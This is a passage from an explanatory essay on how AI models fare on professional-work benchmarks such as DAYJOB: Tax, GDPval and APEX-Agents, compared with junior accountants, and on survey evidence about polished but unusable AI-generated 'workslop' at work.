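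A grader would probably notice that Astra's answer left out the deadline if they compared it with a plainer one that included it. But if they saw two attractive answers that both left it out, they would have to know the rule to realise that anything was missing, and Anna asked because she didn't know it.

Opus made a different kind of mistake on another assignment. It told a separating couple that they weren't legally married and advised them to keep their retirement accounts separate. Surge AI describes this as a plan built on an unverified assumption. Recalculating the figures wouldn't reveal either mistake, because neither is arithmetical.

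An attempt can meet most of the criteria and still fail, so the low pass rates don't mean that nine out of ten attempts were worthless. Suppose an assignment has 20 independent criteria, a pass requires meeting at least 19, and a model meets each one 80% of the time. The model will pass in only about 7% of attempts. If it improves to 85% per criterion, the pass rate rises to 18%. Real criteria aren't independent, but a small improvement can still raise the pass rate a lot when the threshold is this strict. AA-Briefcase was similarly hard at launch, when the best model met every check on only 3% of tasks.

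A 95% threshold is also an imperfect measure of whether work is fit to use. An attempt could fail because it left out several minor workpapers, or pass even though the one criterion it missed was a critical deadline. Requiring attempts to meet every critical criterion would separate these cases better.

Surge AI sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, so it benefits if models appear to need more training in professional work. It has also worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it ranks. The tasks are available online, so other researchers can check whether the criteria are reasonable. The company has since released versions for law and accounting, and it says the accounting version tests whether a model leaves things unchanged when it should.

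### How human professionals compare

The same models do much better on another set of benchmarks. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers created the tasks in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). On the current leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points, whereas it passed 10.8% of attempts at DAYJOB: Tax. The tests differ in subject and scoring, so neither figure measures the model's general reliability.

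Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, also tested 12 licensed junior accountants on simplified tasks from its accounting benchmark (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). They averaged about 37%, and their scores on individual attempts ranged from 0% to about 90%. GPT-5 scored about 69% on the same tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

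The experiment covered only four tasks, and Barton limits the conclusion to well-defined work of medium length. Mercor also has an interest in showing that its benchmarks matter. Still, the accountants' scores are a useful correction to comparisons that treat human work as error-free. Firms already expect juniors to make mistakes and have seniors check their work. An AI system that makes fewer mistakes than juniors do could be safer, provided the seniors keep checking and can recognise its mistakes.

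Models have also improved a lot over time. In early 2025, the best models still scored below the average accountant on these tasks. In GDPval, GPT-5.2 Thinking's score of 70.9% with human graders would raise the speed-up in the formula from 1.12 to 1.75, if review took as long as before.

Much of the remaining difficulty may lie in deciding what needs doing. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval, APEX-Agents and one other benchmark. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on these benchmarks rise, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole jobs. Anna's case fits this view, since the assignment would have been much easier if the prompt had asked for every relevant deadline.

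### Polished work that colleagues have to redo

Workplace evidence could show whether people receive AI work that looks good but isn't usable. The best-known survey is about "workslop", which Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock define in *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (2026) as low-effort AI-generated work that looks plausibly polished but wastes the recipient's time. Of 1,150 US full-time employees, 41% recalled a specific instance that had affected their work, and 53% admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low effort or low quality.

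The survey relies on people's memories of what they received. Nobody inspected the documents, and recipients may have blamed AI for work that a colleague had written badly without it. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out that employees were producing poor memos and slides long before AI. Workers in technology, health care and professional services reported the most workslop. Some health care providers complained of long AI-generated reports in which patients had diagnosed themselves from fitness-tracker data.

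The estimate of workslop's cost is even less reliable. The researchers based it on employees' own reports of their salaries and lost time, according to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside*. Each instance took an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with, which came to $186 per worker per month. But AB magazine reports that dealing with it took only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender hadn't used AI. Counting just those 20 minutes would cut the monthly cost to about $32.

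One of the three researchers, Robichaux, is the chief executive of BetterUp, a coaching company. A BetterUp infographic presents the findings as a leadership problem and promotes the company's product as the solution.

A second survey has different weaknesses but found something similar. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from staff at the software company JetBrains. Of the 299 people who answered the question, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely than other staff to have handled it (73% against 50%). Leads normally review other people's work, so we would expect this difference if senders were leaving the checking to them.

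The benefits in the same survey were larger. In 91% of evaluations of coding agents, technical staff said the tool had saved them time that week, and the median saving was 10 hours. The 1.6 hours can't be subtracted from the 10 because the figures come from different groups of respondents. Self-reported savings can also be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which developers thought AI tools had made them faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

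The closest evidence on whether presentation hides errors comes from workers' descriptions. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 18.9% of respondents described AI as moving work onto the recipient. One complained about colleagues who forward polished drafts in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". This respondent had evidently noticed the lack of checking at least once, but a survey can't count the drafts in which the recipient never noticed an error.

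### Correct work that graders may have marked down

Presentation can also lead graders to reject good work. In about 5% of GPT-5's comparisons, graders said it lost because of broken formatting, and some of those deliverables may have had nothing else wrong. GDPval's time formula counts each of these losses as a failure that needs 404 minutes of human work, but a professional could fix an overcrowded slide much faster. If each took 30 minutes to repair, the expected time would fall from 360 minutes to 341, and GPT-5's speed-up would rise from 1.12 to 1.18.

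That assumes the content was correct, but we can't tell from the graders' reasons whether it was. A grader who opens a report full of black squares may reject it without checking the figures. An audit of the losing deliverables would show how much correct work the graders rejected.

Accepting faulty work can do far more harm than rejecting correct work. A tax firm that rejects a correct but badly presented return loses at most the few hours needed to prepare another, but if it files a well-presented return with an error, the client may face penalties long afterward. A win rate counts both mistakes equally, so two models with the same win rate could expose the firm to very different risks.
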